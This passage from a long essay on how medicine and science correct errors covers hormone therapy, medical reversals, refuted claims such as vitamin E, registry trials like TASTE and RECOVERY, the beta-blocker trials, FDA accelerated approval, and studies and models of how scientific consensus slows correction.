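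Miguel Hernán and colleagues reanalysed the Nurses' Health Study in 2008 as if it had been a trial, following women from the moment they started hormones. Most of the disagreement with the Women's Health Initiative then disappeared, and differences in time since menopause and length of follow-up largely explained the rest. The original analyses had included many women who had already taken hormones for years, so they missed women who had a heart attack soon after starting.

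Nobody has run a large enough trial that counts heart attacks in recently menopausal women, although that was the obvious next step. ELITE, a 2016 trial of 643 women, found that oestrogen slowed the thickening of the neck arteries in women within six years of menopause but not in those ten or more years past it. Artery thickness is a proxy for heart disease, and CAST gave cardiologists good reason to be cautious about such results. Longer follow-up of the women in the Women's Health Initiative has been more reassuring about the overall risk. After 18 years, 27.1% of those assigned hormones had died, compared with 27.6% of those assigned placebo.

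In November 2025 the FDA announced that it would remove its most prominent warnings, known as boxed warnings, about heart disease, breast cancer and dementia from hormone products for menopause. It kept the boxed warning about cancer of the womb lining on oestrogen-only products that act on the whole body. It advised starting treatment before the age of 60 or within ten years of menopause. The case for the change was strongest for low-dose vaginal oestrogen, which barely raises blood levels of the hormone and which the Women's Health Initiative never tested. The government also claimed that early treatment may cut the risk of cardiovascular disease by as much as half, which went well beyond the evidence from randomized trials. The finding that hormones are a poor way to prevent chronic disease in older women still stands. In 2022 the US Preventive Services Task Force, an independent panel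 that advises American doctors on prevention, again recommended against using them for that purpose.

The three delays, as far as they can be dated, are these:

| Treatment | Before the test | Before agreement | Before practice changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs against extra heartbeats | 7 years (1982 pilot to 1989) | Up to 3 years | Labels changed within weeks |
| Marrow transplants for breast cancer | 7 years (Eddy's 1992 review to 1999) | About 1 year | 1 to 2 years |
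| Hormones to prevent heart disease | 11 years (1991 announcement to 2002) | Less than a year | About 1 year |

The starting dates mark the first organized challenge, but doctors had used hormones for decades before that. Practice changed faster than it did for ulcers. In the first half of 2003, American doctors wrote 66% fewer prescriptions for the leading combined hormone pill than a year earlier. It probably helped that all three trials showed the treatment was dangerous, or at least harsh with no offsetting benefit, and that stopping a drug is simpler than learning to use a new one.

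### How often trials overturn established practice

Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019), in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, tried to count reversals systematically. They found 3,017 randomized trials of a medical practice in *JAMA* and *The Lancet* from 2003 to 2017 and the *New England Journal of Medicine* from 2011 to 2017. Of these, 1,373 tested new practices and 1,644 tested established ones. In 415 of the trials of established practices, the practice did no better than an earlier or lesser standard. The researchers then looked for systematic reviews of each practice, dropped 19 cases that a review had contradicted, and ended with 396 reversals.

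The overturned treatments come from most areas of medicine. Stroke guidelines recommended compression stockings to prevent blood clots in the legs, but the stockings made no difference in a trial of about 2,500 patients, with clots forming in 10% of those who wore them and 10.5% of those who did not. The stockings also caused more side effects. In people with torn knee cartilage and arthritis, surgery improved movement no more than physical therapy did after six months. By one estimate, American surgeons were doing this type of operation more than 465,000 times a year.

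Dividing 415 by 1,644 gives 25%, but the share of all medical practices that are useless could be much lower, because researchers do not choose practices to test at random. They rarely spend years testing a treatment that nobody doubts, such as insulin for type 1 diabetes. Suppose, hypothetically, that doctors use 1,000 practices, of which 100 are doubtful. If 40% of the doubtful practices and 2% of the others are useless, the true error rate is 58 in 1,000, or about 6%. If researchers test 50 of the doubtful practices and 30 of the others, they will find about 21 useless ones among the 80, or 26%.

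Counts from different sources vary widely, as one would expect if selection matters. An earlier survey by some of the same researchers, which Prasad and Ioannidis cite, found that 146 of 363 articles testing standard care (40%) contradicted it. Haslam, Gill and colleagues (2021), in *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis*, found only 68 apparent reversals among 495 trials of established practices in cancer journals (14%). Journals may also prefer surprising results, which would raise the figures. Herrera-Perez and colleagues defined "established" broadly, including practices that doctors used only occasionally. Systematic reviews were inconclusive in 28% of their cases, and the researchers found no systematic review for another 20%.

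Selection can also hide errors. Many cardiologists in the 1980s thought it unethical to test the drugs for extra heartbeats, so a count of trials from that period would have missed one of the worst mistakes in medicine. Prasad and Ioannidis cite an evaluation of the Cochrane database, a collection of systematic reviews, in which the evidence could neither support nor refute 49% of treatments. They also note that 48% of one American cardiology body's recommendations rested on expert opinion alone. The 25% is probably too high for all of medicine, but the true figure is unknown because nobody has tested a random sample of medical practices.

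Herrera-Perez and colleagues found that non-industry sources alone paid for 64% of the trials that overturned established treatments, and industry alone paid for 9%. Among all trials in a large public registry, industry paid for 35% to 49%. In cancer, 41% of the reversing trials had some industry funding, compared with 78% of randomized trials generally. The comparison is rough, because many registered trials test new drugs, which companies tend to fund. A company gains little from testing a product that doctors already buy. New and expensive drugs are an exception: companies paid for 9 of the 11 trials that reversed the use of a targeted cancer drug, and Haslam and colleagues suggest that others may not have been able to afford them.

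Haslam and colleagues also measured how long cancer doctors had used each practice before the trial that reversed it. The median was 9 years and the longest was 50 years. These are minimum figures, because the researchers counted from the earliest use they could document.

### What happens after a refutation

A refuted claim can survive in the literature for years. *Persistence of Contradicted Claims in the Literature* (Tatsioni, Bonitsis and Ioannidis, 2007) traces the belief that vitamin E prevents heart disease. In 1993, two large observational studies found about 40% fewer cardiovascular events among men and women who took supplements. A randomized trial of 2,002 heart patients seemed to confirm this in 1996. In January 2000, the much larger HOPE trial found no benefit, and a pooled analysis in late 2004 found slightly more deaths at high doses.

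Tatsioni and colleagues read a sample of the articles that cited either of the 1993 studies and judged whether each was favourable to vitamin E:

| Year | Favourable | Equivocal | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 77% | 21% | 2% |
| 2001 | 57% | 29% | 14% |
| 2005 | 50% | 16% | 34% |

The percentages of favourable articles make the claim for vitamin E look more durable than it was, because people who have given up on it have little reason to cite the old studies, and those who still do are disproportionately believers. The researchers read every third citing article from 1997, every second from 2001 and all of them from 2005. Scaling up their samples gives about 123 favourable articles in 1997, 64 in 2001 and 28 in 2005, a fall of more than three-quarters. Some of that decline is due to age, but the vitamin E studies lost citations much faster than other 1993 papers from the same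 journal.

Among the 2001 and 2005 articles, 23% of those that cited the HOPE trial were favourable to vitamin E, compared with 74% of those that did not. Articles in general medical journals were also much less favourable than those in specialty journals. Some authors may have left the trial out on purpose, but many laboratory researchers had probably never read it. They wanted a sentence explaining why their work on antioxidants mattered, and they could cite the 1993 studies for that.

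Many researchers once expected beta-carotene, a substance in carrots, to prevent cancer, a hope raised by an influential review in 1981. Trials published in 1994 and 1996 found that supplements did not prevent cancer, and in two of the three main trials the people taking them got more lung cancer. In 2006, 10 of the 16 articles that cited the 1981 review (62.5%) were still favourable to the claim, though the sample is small. Nine of the ten did not mention any of the trials that had contradicted it, and most of them reported experiments on animals or human tissue.

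Those who did discuss the contrary trials of vitamin E defended it with many arguments. They said that the trials had used the synthetic form or the wrong dose, and that patients should have taken the vitamin with fatty food or with other antioxidants. They also said that the patients' arteries were already too diseased, or that the trials had not lasted the five years or more that the vitamin might need. Tatsioni and colleagues accept that some of these points may be valid, but think the range of arguments is consistent with defending a belief no matter what.

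The claim that vitamin E needs more than five years to work undercut the evidence that had started the belief, since the 1993 studies had found the benefit in people who took it for about two years. The point about diseased arteries was more reasonable, because HOPE had enrolled patients at high risk and the 1993 studies had followed healthy people, and it could be tested. In 2005 the Women's Health Study reported on nearly 40,000 healthy women, half of whom had taken the natural form of the vitamin for about ten years. They had no significant reduction in major cardiovascular events, although somewhat fewer of them died of cardiovascular causes. These results greatly weakened the defences based on form, duration or stage of disease.

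The same kind of defence, that a trial had studied the wrong patients, proved largely wrong for vitamin E but partly right for hormones. Supporters of oestrogen as protection against dementia objected that the women in the relevant part of the Women's Health Initiative were too old, and in 2006, two years after its results came out, 62% of articles citing the main observational study were still favourable. Age did turn out to matter for heart disease, but whether it matters for dementia is still unsettled. A reader in 2002 could not have predicted the difference between vitamin E and hormones from the form of the argument. Finding it took more trials, or at least a reanalysis of the old ones.

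Practice can take longer to change when a refuted treatment earns doctors and hospitals money. Cardiologists often treat stable angina, which is chest pain that comes on with effort, by opening the narrowed artery and inserting a stent. In the COURAGE trial, published in 2007, all 2,287 patients with this condition got good drug treatment, and half were also assigned a stent at the start. After about four and a half years, 19.0% of the stent group had died or had a heart attack, against 18.5% of the others. According to Prasad and Ioannidis, who rely on a 2010 newspaper report, stenting fell by 13% nationally in the month after publication and was back at its earlier level by 2010.

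That figure includes stents for heart attacks in progress, where they save lives, so stenting for stable patients may have fallen by more than the total did. It certainly fell after American heart specialists published criteria for appropriate use in 2009. Non-emergency procedures in a large national registry dropped by about a third between 2010 and 2014. Most of the change came after insurers and hospitals began to look at the criteria, so the trial alone was probably not enough to cause it.

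Defenders of stenting raised three main objections to COURAGE:

- Selection. The trial had screened more than 35,000 patients to find its 2,287, and doctors might have kept out those who needed a stent most. This was a reasonable worry. The ISCHEMIA trial, which reported in 2019, answered much of it by enrolling 5,179 patients with moderate or severe shortage of blood to the heart, most of them before anyone had looked at their arteries by catheter. About as many died in the group sent for early procedures as in the other, 145 against 144.
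- Crossover. About a third of the patients assigned drugs alone later had a stent or bypass surgery. This would be a serious flaw in a trial of whether stents work. COURAGE asked whether doctors should start with a stent or with drugs, and two-thirds of the patients who started with drugs never needed a procedure.
- Size. COURAGE could not rule out a reduction of up to 13% in deaths and heart attacks. That is true, but it is a reason to run a larger trial and a poor reason to go on giving everyone a stent.

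A better defence was that stents relieve chest pain, as COURAGE had found in the first years of follow-up. A doctor who offers a stent for that reason is not ignoring the trial, but many patients mistakenly believed the stent would also prevent a heart attack.

In 2012 cardiologists published FAME 2, a trial that used pressure measurements inside the artery to choose which narrowings to treat. Patients who got stents had fewer later procedures than those who did not, but the two groups did not differ in heart attacks or deaths from heart disease. Prasad and Ioannidis calculate that doctors had to place 10 stents to avoid one later procedure in FAME 2 and 12 in COURAGE, so the new method had changed little. They also criticize pooled analyses, some by cardiologists who place stents, that mixed stable patients with patients who still had a poor blood supply after a heart attack.

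Prasad and Ioannidis propose that reviving a refuted practice should require evidence at least as rigorous as the trial that refuted it, with outcomes and comparison groups of the same quality. FAME 2 would not meet this standard because its main benefit was fewer later procedures, a weaker outcome than death. The rule would also have excluded the defence of hormones for younger women, which rested on subgroups and a proxy outcome. That is a real drawback, but mostly for women who want protection from future disease, since trials have confirmed that hormones relieve hot flushes.

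Some defenders of challenged treatments have tried to shift the burden of proof. Many American hospitals require staff to put on gowns and gloves before treating patients who carry resistant bacteria. Two trials that randomized whole intensive care units found no reduction in the spread of the bacteria. One response was that hospitals should stop only if someone shows that the practice does harm. That may be defensible for a precaution that needs almost no time or money, but gowning takes up staff time at every visit. Applied generally, the argument would keep every useless treatment in use until someone paid for a second, harder trial.

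## Cheaper trials and faster answers, 2013 to 2026

The trials that overturned medical treatments came late partly because they were hard to run. Since 2013 researchers have made some trials far cheaper, while medicine's standards of evidence have changed much less. This makes it possible to compare how errors get corrected within one field when trials cost more and when they cost less.

Much of the cost of a conventional trial comes from paperwork. Research staff fill in long forms, monitors check the forms against patients' records, a committee re-judges each heart attack or stroke, and patients come back for extra appointments. *Large simple randomized controlled trials* (Buccheri, James and colleagues, 2025) attributes part of this burden to an over-strict reading of international guidelines. Statisticians argued in 1984 for large trials with very little paperwork, and in 1988 researchers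 reported ISIS-2, a trial of that kind with 17,187 heart attack patients. National health records that computers can link have since made such trials much easier to run.

### Running a trial inside a registry

Since 2009 Swedish hospitals have entered heart patients in a national registry called SWEDEHEART. Ole Fröbert and other cardiologists used it for TASTE, a trial of clot removal, a common step in treating heart attacks. When a clot blocks a heart artery, doctors thread a thin tube to the blockage, open the artery with a balloon and usually leave a stent. In the 2000s some began to suck out the clot first. In TAPAS, a trial of 1,071 patients at a single hospital, those who had the clot removed were less likely to die within a year. *Will this trial change my practice*, a conference discussion of TASTE, cites a pooled analysis of 25 trials that found 29% fewer deaths with clot removal.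 But when Swedish researchers compared patients in the registry, those who had the clot removed were somewhat more likely to die.

TASTE used the registry in which cardiologists already had to enter each patient's details before treatment. The researchers added a module that checked whether the patient was eligible and, once the patient had agreed aloud, randomly assigned the treatment within seconds. The patient confirmed the agreement in writing within 24 hours. Because every Swedish resident has a personal identification number, the researchers could look up deaths in the population register and new heart attacks in hospital records, without arranging follow-up visits.

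Fröbert, Lagerqvist and colleagues (2013), in *Thrombus Aspiration during ST-Segment Elevation Myocardial Infarction*, report a trial at all 29 Swedish hospitals that treat heart attacks by opening the blocked artery with a catheter, plus one hospital each in Iceland and Denmark. Between mid-2010 and March 2013 they enrolled 7,244 patients, including 60% of everyone in Sweden and Iceland who had this procedure for an ST-elevation heart attack. They lost track of no patients.

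Wachtell, Lagerqvist and colleagues (2016) report in *Novel Trial Designs* that the trial added about $300,000 to the cost of running the registry, or $50 per patient, though dividing by the 7,244 patients gives $41. The Women's Health Initiative spent about $15,700 per woman in its trial of combined hormones. The comparison is unfair because the hormone trial followed women for five years and the $41 excludes the cost of the registry itself, which Swedish health authorities pay for. The geophysicists who towed a magnetometer behind survey ships also relied on something they had not paid for.

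Low cost also helped when the researchers overestimated the death rate. They had expected 6.3% of patients to die within a month and planned for 5,000 patients. When enrolment neared that number, only 2.9% had died, too few to give a clear answer, so they raised the target to about 7,100. At $41 each, the extra patients cost less than $100,000.

Within 30 days, 2.8% of the patients assigned to clot removal had died, against 3.0% of the others. After a year the figures were 5.3% and 5.6%. The results are still compatible with a fall in deaths of up to 22% at one year, so TASTE did not prove that clot removal is useless, but the 29% fall from the earlier trials now looks very unlikely.

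A conventional trial of the same question, TOTAL, ran at almost the same time. Its researchers started in August 2010, enrolled 10,732 patients at 87 hospitals in 20 countries, and reported in March 2015, a year and a half after TASTE. They also found no benefit. Both trials enrolled about 220 patients a month, but TOTAL needed nearly three times as many hospitals. Unlike TASTE, TOTAL found more strokes after clot removal (0.7% of patients within 30 days, against 0.3% without it). In TASTE, about 0.5% of each group had a stroke or similar complication before leaving hospital. TOTAL's excess may be due to chance, since it rests on about 50 strokes, or the Swedish records used in TASTE may have missed some strokes, since a registry trial can count only the events that hospitals already record.

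The design also leaves out some of the sickest patients. Of the patients who did not join TASTE, 10.6% died within a month. Those who died were often too ill to consent, so the trial provides little evidence about such patients.

Swedish doctors responded quickly. *Assessing the Nationwide Impact of a Registry-Based Randomized Clinical Trial* (2019), by Buccheri, Sarno and colleagues, finds a lasting shift about four months after the results came out. Doctors used clot removal in 39.8% of patients during the trial and 11.8% afterwards. The first figure exaggerates the change because it includes patients randomly assigned to clot removal. Doctors chose it for about 25% of patients outside the trial. Those patients were unusual in other ways, but a fall from 25% to 12% would still mean that use had roughly halved.

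Cheap data without randomization can lead doctors to change practice just as fast in the wrong direction. An early analysis of Swedish registry data suggested that patients with drug-coated stents died more often than those with plain metal stents. Swedish doctors cut their use of coated stents from about 60% in 2005 to 15% in 2007, but long-term results from randomized trials later did not confirm the danger.

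### Hydroxychloroquine in the spring of 2020

Hydroxychloroquine is an old malaria drug that doctors also use for lupus. Early in 2020 researchers reported that it blocked the new coronavirus in laboratory cultures, and a few small studies of patients looked promising. In March, American doctors in specialties that seldom prescribe hydroxychloroquine or the related drug chloroquine wrote about 75,000 new prescriptions for the two drugs, up from about 1,100 in February. On 28 March the FDA authorized emergency use in hospital patients.

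Researchers at Oxford had just started the RECOVERY trial, which they modelled on ISIS-2. Hospital staff trained for it in about 20 minutes. They gave each patient a three-page leaflet, filled in a one-page electronic form at the start, and filled in another when the patient left hospital, died or reached 28 days. The researchers collected much of the rest from national health records, using each patient's NHS number. They also compared several drugs with a single group who received usual care, which took fewer patients than giving each drug its own comparison group.

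*Effect of Hydroxychloroquine in Hospitalized Patients with Covid-19* (RECOVERY Collaborative Group, 2020) compared 1,561 patients assigned the drug with 3,155 assigned usual care, all enrolled at 176 British hospitals between 25 March and 5 June. According to medwireNews, 27.0% of patients on the drug and 25.0% of those on usual care died within 28 days. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial was large enough to rule out a reduction in deaths of more than about 3%. The investigators announced the result on 5 June, the day enrollment for the drug ended, and the FDA withdrew its authorization for the drug on 15 June.

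Changes in prescribing did not closely match those dates. American hospital doctors had largely stopped using the drug by early June, after an FDA warning in April about dangerous heart rhythms and two large observational studies in May that found no benefit. In Britain, the chief medical officers had asked doctors at the start of April to use unproven treatments only in trials, so there was little routine use to stop. India's national guidance recommended the drug for mild cases until September 2021. RECOVERY had studied hospital patients, so the drug's supporters could still say, as defenders of vitamin E had, that the trial had tested the wrong people.

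Buccheri, James and colleagues put the cost of RECOVERY at £20 million, or less than £40 "per patient/per answer", which divides the total by both the number of patients and the number of drugs tested. With about 48,000 patients by April 2023, the cost per patient was about £420. That was still very little for 13 results that changed practice, including the finding in June 2020 that a cheap steroid, dexamethasone, saves lives.

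### Beta-blockers, tested again after forty years

Several trials in the early 1980s, including the Norwegian trial of 1981, showed that beta-blockers, which slow the heart and lower its need for oxygen, save lives after a heart attack. In another of these trials, 7.2% of patients on the beta-blocker propranolol died, compared with 9.8% on placebo. The trials were sound, and they measured deaths. Doctors then prescribed beta-blockers to nearly every heart attack survivor, often for life.

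Since then, doctors have begun reopening the artery within hours and prescribing statins and stronger drugs against clots, so many patients keep a heart that pumps normally. Cardiologists measure this with the ejection fraction, the share of the blood in the heart's main chamber that leaves with each beat, and count 50% or more as normal. Patients in the old trials had far more damage for the drugs being tested to guard against. The consensus was right in 1985 but had become doubtful by about 2005, though no one had made a mistake.

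Beta-blockers are old and cheap, so few people had a commercial reason to check. Public bodies and charities paid for most of the new trials, which compared beta-blockers with no beta-blockers and followed patients for about three and a half years. In the table, a ratio below 1 favours the drugs.

| Trial or analysis | Patients | Ejection fraction | Main outcome | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
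| REDUCE-AMI, 2024 | 5,020 | 50% or more | Death or heart attack | 0.96 (0.79 to 1.16) |
| REBOOT, 2025 | About 8,400 | Above 40% | Death, heart attack or heart failure | 1.04 (0.89 to 1.22) |
| BETAMI-DANBLOCK, 2025 | 5,574 | 40% or more | Death or any of several heart and circulation problems | 0.85 (0.75 to 0.98) |
| Pooled, normal hearts | 17,801 | 50% or more | Death, heart attack or heart failure | 0.97 (0.87 to 1.07) |
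| Pooled, mildly weakened hearts | 1,885 | 40% to 49% | Death, heart attack or heart failure | 0.75 (0.58 to 0.97) |

BETAMI and DANBLOCK, a Norwegian and a Danish trial that merged because both were recruiting too slowly, found a benefit from beta-blockers, unlike the other trials. *The prognostic impact of beta blockers in ischemic heart failure* reports that 14.2% of patients on beta-blockers had a problem, against 16.3% of those not taking them, mostly because of fewer heart attacks. *Treatment Effect of Beta-Blocker Therapy After Acute Myocardial Infarction* suggests two main reasons for the conflict with REBOOT. The Scandinavian trials had more patients with mildly weakened hearts, and their patients took less of the other modern medication. The first reason cannot explain much, since such patients made up about 15% of the Scandinavian trials and 12% of REBOOT. The second is more plausible,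 but nobody has tested it.

*Beta-Blockers after Myocardial Infarction with Normal Ejection Fraction* (Kristensen, Rossello and colleagues, 2025) removed most of the conflict by pooling individual patient data from five trials and counting the same outcomes in each. Among patients whose hearts still pumped normally, 8.1% of those on beta-blockers and 8.3% of the others died, had a heart attack or developed heart failure. Deaths were no lower on the drugs (335 against 326). Patients on the drugs had fewer heart attacks (360 against 407), but the difference could be due to chance. If it is real, doctors would have to treat about 220 people for three and a half years to prevent one heart attack.

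The benefit for patients with mildly weakened hearts is less certain. *β blockers after myocardial infarction with mildly reduced ejection fraction* (2025) pools patients from four trials, each too small to answer the question alone. The confidence interval only just excludes no effect, and the ejection fraction range of 40% to 49% is a convention with no known biological basis. But a benefit in that range is plausible, because it is widely accepted that the drugs help patients below 40%.

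Trials of stopping the drugs are harder to interpret. ABYSS could not show that patients who stopped did as well as those who continued, largely because more of those who stopped were hospitalized. SMART-DECISION found that stopping was safe. Combined, the two trials put the risk after stopping at 1.09 times the risk of continuing. The top of the uncertainty range was 1.24, just under the limit of 1.25 that the researchers had set in advance. The case for stopping the drug after years of taking it is therefore weaker than the case for not starting it.

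As of September 2026, neither the American nor the European guideline on beta-blockers after a heart attack had taken account of REBOOT or BETAMI-DANBLOCK. *Beta-Blocker Therapy After Acute Myocardial Infarction* (Cosentino, Cutore and colleagues, 2026) reports that the American guideline of 2025 still strongly recommends starting the drugs in the first 24 hours for all patients who can take them, whatever their ejection fraction. Separate American advice suggests reconsidering the drugs after a year in stable patients. The European guideline of 2023 strongly recommends them for patients with an ejection fraction of 40% or below and makes a weaker recommendation for the rest. However, new European advice on heart failure supports the drugs for patients with weakened hearts and an ejection fraction of up to 50%.

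Jernberg (2026), in *Beta-blockers after myocardial infarction*, wants the guidelines to stop recommending routine beta-blockers for patients with normal hearts and no other reason to take them. Jernberg was the senior author of REDUCE-AMI and so has a stake in this, but the pooled analysis supports him. This change would not affect everyone with a normal heart. In the Scandinavian trials, about half of the people screened were ineligible, mainly because they needed beta-blockers for something else.

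### Rules that force a test

A regulator can also require testing as a condition of keeping a product on the market. In 1992, three years after CAST, the FDA set up accelerated approval, which lets the agency approve a drug for a serious disease based on a proxy that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial.

Companies have often been slow to finish the confirmatory trials that accelerated approval requires. The inspector general of the US health department reported in 2022 that 104 of the 278 accelerated approvals the FDA had granted by the end of 2021 still had unfinished confirmatory trials. For 35 of the 104, at least one trial had passed its original completion date, in a few cases by more than five years. Between 2018 and 2021 Medicare and Medicaid, the two big public insurers, spent more than $18 billion on 18 of the drugs with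 overdue trials.

Makena, a hormone injection meant to prevent premature birth, shows how the delay arises. The FDA approved it in 2011, but the company did not report the confirmatory trial until 2019. In that trial of 1,708 women, 11.0% of those given the drug gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5% of those given a placebo. More than three-quarters of the women came from outside the United States, probably because American women could get the drug without entering a trial, as breast cancer patients could with marrow transplants. The company contested the withdrawal, and the drug stayed on sale until 2023.

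Since the end of 2022 the FDA has been able to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. It used this power in March 2024, when it declined to approve Regeneron's lymphoma drug odronextamab. The company said the only obstacle was enrolment in its confirmatory trials. FDA officials had calculated in 2022 that failed cancer uses stayed on the market for a median of 3.8 years if the confirmatory trial was already running at approval and 7.3 years if it was not. Companies that start trials early may be better organized in other ways, so the rule may shorten the delay by less than this 3.5-year difference.

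The rule guarantees a trial, but the trial may not be decisive. A 2024 study of 46 cancer drug uses approved between 2013 and 2017 found that only 20 had been shown to lengthen life or improve its quality. The FDA had still given regular approval to 29 of the 46, because a company can often satisfy the requirement with a trial that measures a second proxy.

### How much of the speed came from low cost

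The length of follow-up explains more of the difference in speed between these trials than their price does:

| Trial | Design | Follow-up for the main result | From first patient to result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RECOVERY, hydroxychloroquine | Simplified | 28 days | 10 weeks |
| CAST, drugs against extra heartbeats | Conventional | 10 months on average | About 2 years |
| TASTE, clot removal | Registry | 30 days | About 3 years |
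| TOTAL, clot removal | Conventional | 6 months | About 4.5 years |
| REDUCE-AMI, beta-blockers | Registry | 3.5 years | About 6.5 years |
| Women's Health Initiative, combined hormones | Conventional | 5.2 years on average | About 9 years |

REDUCE-AMI used the same Swedish registry as TASTE and took twice as long, because heart attacks and deaths among well-treated survivors take years to build up. CAST, a conventional trial, produced results faster than either, partly because the drugs it tested were so harmful.

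RECOVERY also had advantages that other trials could not get by changing their design. Thousands of patients with the same disease arrived within weeks, about a quarter of them died within a month, and one national health service ran almost all the hospitals.

The emergency alone does not explain RECOVERY's speed, though, since American researchers had the same emergency and more money. FDA officials counted 2,895 arms in Covid-19 treatment trials worldwide and judged that only about 5% were both randomized and large enough to give a useful answer. The main American government trial of hydroxychloroquine in hospital patients had enrolled 479 people when it stopped, two weeks after RECOVERY reported. The British had a simple protocol that busy wards could follow, and medical leaders who told doctors to use it. Central organization probably mattered as much as low cost. The two are hard to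 separate, because using one short form both lowers a trial's cost and makes it easier for 176 hospitals to join.

The delays for the three practices are these:

| Practice | Before the test | Before agreement | Before practice changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clot removal in heart attacks | 3 years (2010 registry analysis to TASTE) | 2 years (US guideline, 2015) | About 4 months in Sweden |
| Hydroxychloroquine for hospital patients | 10 weeks | 10 days, in the United States | Mostly before the result |
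| Beta-blockers for normal hearts | 8 years (start of REDUCE-AMI, 2017, to the pooled analysis, 2025) | Not yet complete | Not yet known |

Swedish doctors changed their practice on clot removal before the guidelines changed, so the second and third delays overlapped. It probably helped that they had run the trial themselves.

TASTE and TOTAL are the closest thing to a controlled comparison of trial costs, since both tested the same treatment at the same time. TASTE's registry design saved a great deal of money but only about a year and a half, and it may have been less able to detect strokes. The low cost probably matters more than the speed, because it can determine whether anyone runs a trial at all. A Swedish team with public money and a registry could afford to test whether an old generic drug still works. But a registry trial needs a treatment that many hospitals already give and an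 outcome they already record, and researchers in countries without linked national records cannot easily run one.

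## Studies and models of how agreement slows correction, 1978 to 2026

Cheaper trials have shortened the wait for evidence about old treatments, but someone still has to want that evidence, and then the field has to accept it. Both depend on what most people in the field already believe. A strong consensus makes them think the accepted view is less likely to be wrong, and it can keep dissenters quiet. Since the 1970s, historians and economists have tried to measure these effects, and philosophers and economists have built formal models of how they might work.

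### Do older scientists hold out longest?

The German physicist Max Planck thought that a new truth seldom converts its opponents, and becomes accepted only after they die and younger scientists who learned it as students replace them. If so, agreement should take about as long as a career, and even a very good test could not shorten the delay much.

David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested this claim against the reception of Darwin in *Planck's Principle* (1978). They read what British scientists wrote in the decade after *On the Origin of Species* came out in 1859, and recorded who had accepted by 1869 that species evolve. Their sample is usually given as 67 scientists, though the medical-history journal Hektoen International gives 78. Those who had accepted evolution by 1869 were about 40 on average when the book appeared, and those who still rejected it were about 48. Age accounted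 for less than a tenth of the variation in who accepted it.

Hektoen's summary, that age had no influence, is therefore slightly overstated, but Planck's claim fits the evidence poorly. Hull and his colleagues followed the same people for ten years, so the acceptances they counted came from scientists who had learned their subject before Darwin published, not from a new generation. The study is limited because scientists who kept quiet left nothing to record, and because many who accepted that species evolve still doubted natural selection, Darwin's explanation of how. Diamond later found that age also had only a weak influence on whether economic historians took up statistical methods. Older geologists even accepted plate tectonics sooner than younger ones, perhaps because established scientists risk less by backing a new idea.

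### What happens when a leading scientist dies

Old scientists could still slow correction without being stubborn, if their standing discouraged others from entering the field. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) looked for this effect in the subfields of eminent life scientists who died while still active. They compared the number of papers published in each subfield before and after the death with the numbers in similar subfields whose leading scientist had lived.

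The design is good because the date of a death usually has little to do with the state of a field's ideas. Simply comparing fields with strong and weak leaders would be much less informative, since strong leaders may gather in fields where the science is going well.

In a working version of the study, Azoulay and colleagues examined 452 such deaths. The dead scientist's collaborators published far fewer papers afterward, while everyone else published 8.6% more on average. The additional papers drew on different earlier research and were unusually likely to become highly cited, and their authors were more likely to be new to the field.

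The reason seems to be partly that outsiders are reluctant to challenge a leader who is still alive, as Azoulay and colleagues conclude. They also found that even after a leader died, newcomers entered only the subfields that were less hostile to outside ideas. A count of rejected papers and grants would miss much of this reluctance, because people who expect a hostile reception may never submit anything.

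An increase of 8.6% is about one extra paper for every twelve that outsiders were already publishing, so leading scientists had not kept them out altogether. Azoulay and colleagues also measured entry and citations rather than correction. A newcomer may take up a different question without showing that the old leader was wrong, and a highly cited paper can be mistaken. The study gives good evidence that one person's standing affects which ideas others pursue, but it cannot show how many errors survived as a result.

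### Centralized communities and replication

Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019), in *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, come closer to measuring error. They took 51,292 published claims that a particular drug raises or lowers the activity of a particular gene in human cells. They compared each claim with the results of a large American programme that used automated equipment to measure the effects of thousands of compounds on genes, and counted it as replicated if the automated result went in the same direction. Guessing would succeed about half the time, so a replication rate of 50% means that the claims carried no information.

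Overall, 56% of the claims replicated. Danchev and colleagues then kept only the 21,181 claims for which the effect in the automated experiments held up across different cells, doses and durations, because an effect that changes with the conditions cannot fairly refute a published claim. Of these, 60% replicated. Claims supported by about seven papers replicated 45.5% more often than chance, or about 73% of the time if chance is 50%. Repeated study therefore seems to filter out errors, but 89% of the claims appeared in only one paper.

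Danchev and colleagues studied the effect of centralization on replication, using 2,493 claims that each had support from several papers. A community is centralized if a few people write most of the papers on a claim, so they measured how unequally the papers on each claim were spread among their authors. The odds of replication in the most centralized communities were 0.36 times those in the least centralized. For example, if 75% of claims replicated in the least centralized communities, about 52% would replicate in the most centralized ones.

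They also found a likely reason. Two papers on the same claim disagreed about the direction of the effect in 1% of cases when they shared an author and in 11% when they did not. A claim with many supporting papers from a centralized community was about as likely to replicate as one with a single paper. Nissen and colleagues had worried that publication bias could turn false claims into accepted facts, and Danchev and colleagues think this worry applies mainly to centralized communities.

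Large, robust effects may also attract many independent teams, while marginal effects may interest only the people who first reported them. Danchev and colleagues adjusted for how much each effect varied between conditions, which removes some of this problem but probably not all. The automated measurements could also share an error with the papers. *Scientific discovery in a model-centric framework*, a mathematical study from 2019, proves that in its model of research the rate at which results reproduce has no causal effect on whether a community settles on the truth. Danchev and colleagues measured whether claims were right, but not how long it took to correct the wrong ones.

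### How a better view can die out

In the 2018 article that discusses bloodletting and mastectomy, Akerlof and Michaillat also model mathematically how a field can move away from the truth even though everyone in it does competent work. In the model, two views compete, and nobody knows which is better. Each established scientist holds one view for life and trains λ students a year, who adopt that view. An established scientist chosen at random then decides whether each trainee gets a permanent post. Rejected trainees leave the field.

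Holders of the better view do better research on average, but research is noisy, so good candidates sometimes fail and bad ones sometimes succeed. If the evaluators are fair, a candidate who holds the better view has a chance α of rejection, and a candidate who holds the worse view has a chance β of acceptance. The better candidates then succeed with probability 1 − α. The difference between the two success rates is

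1 − α − β

A field's discriminating power is how much more often its tests reject a false view than a true one. It is high if experiments are clear and evaluators pay attention to them, and close to zero if the evidence is poor or nobody uses it.

Let σ be the share of established scientists who hold the better view. Without bias, it grows each year by

λ × σ × (1 − σ) × (1 − α − β)

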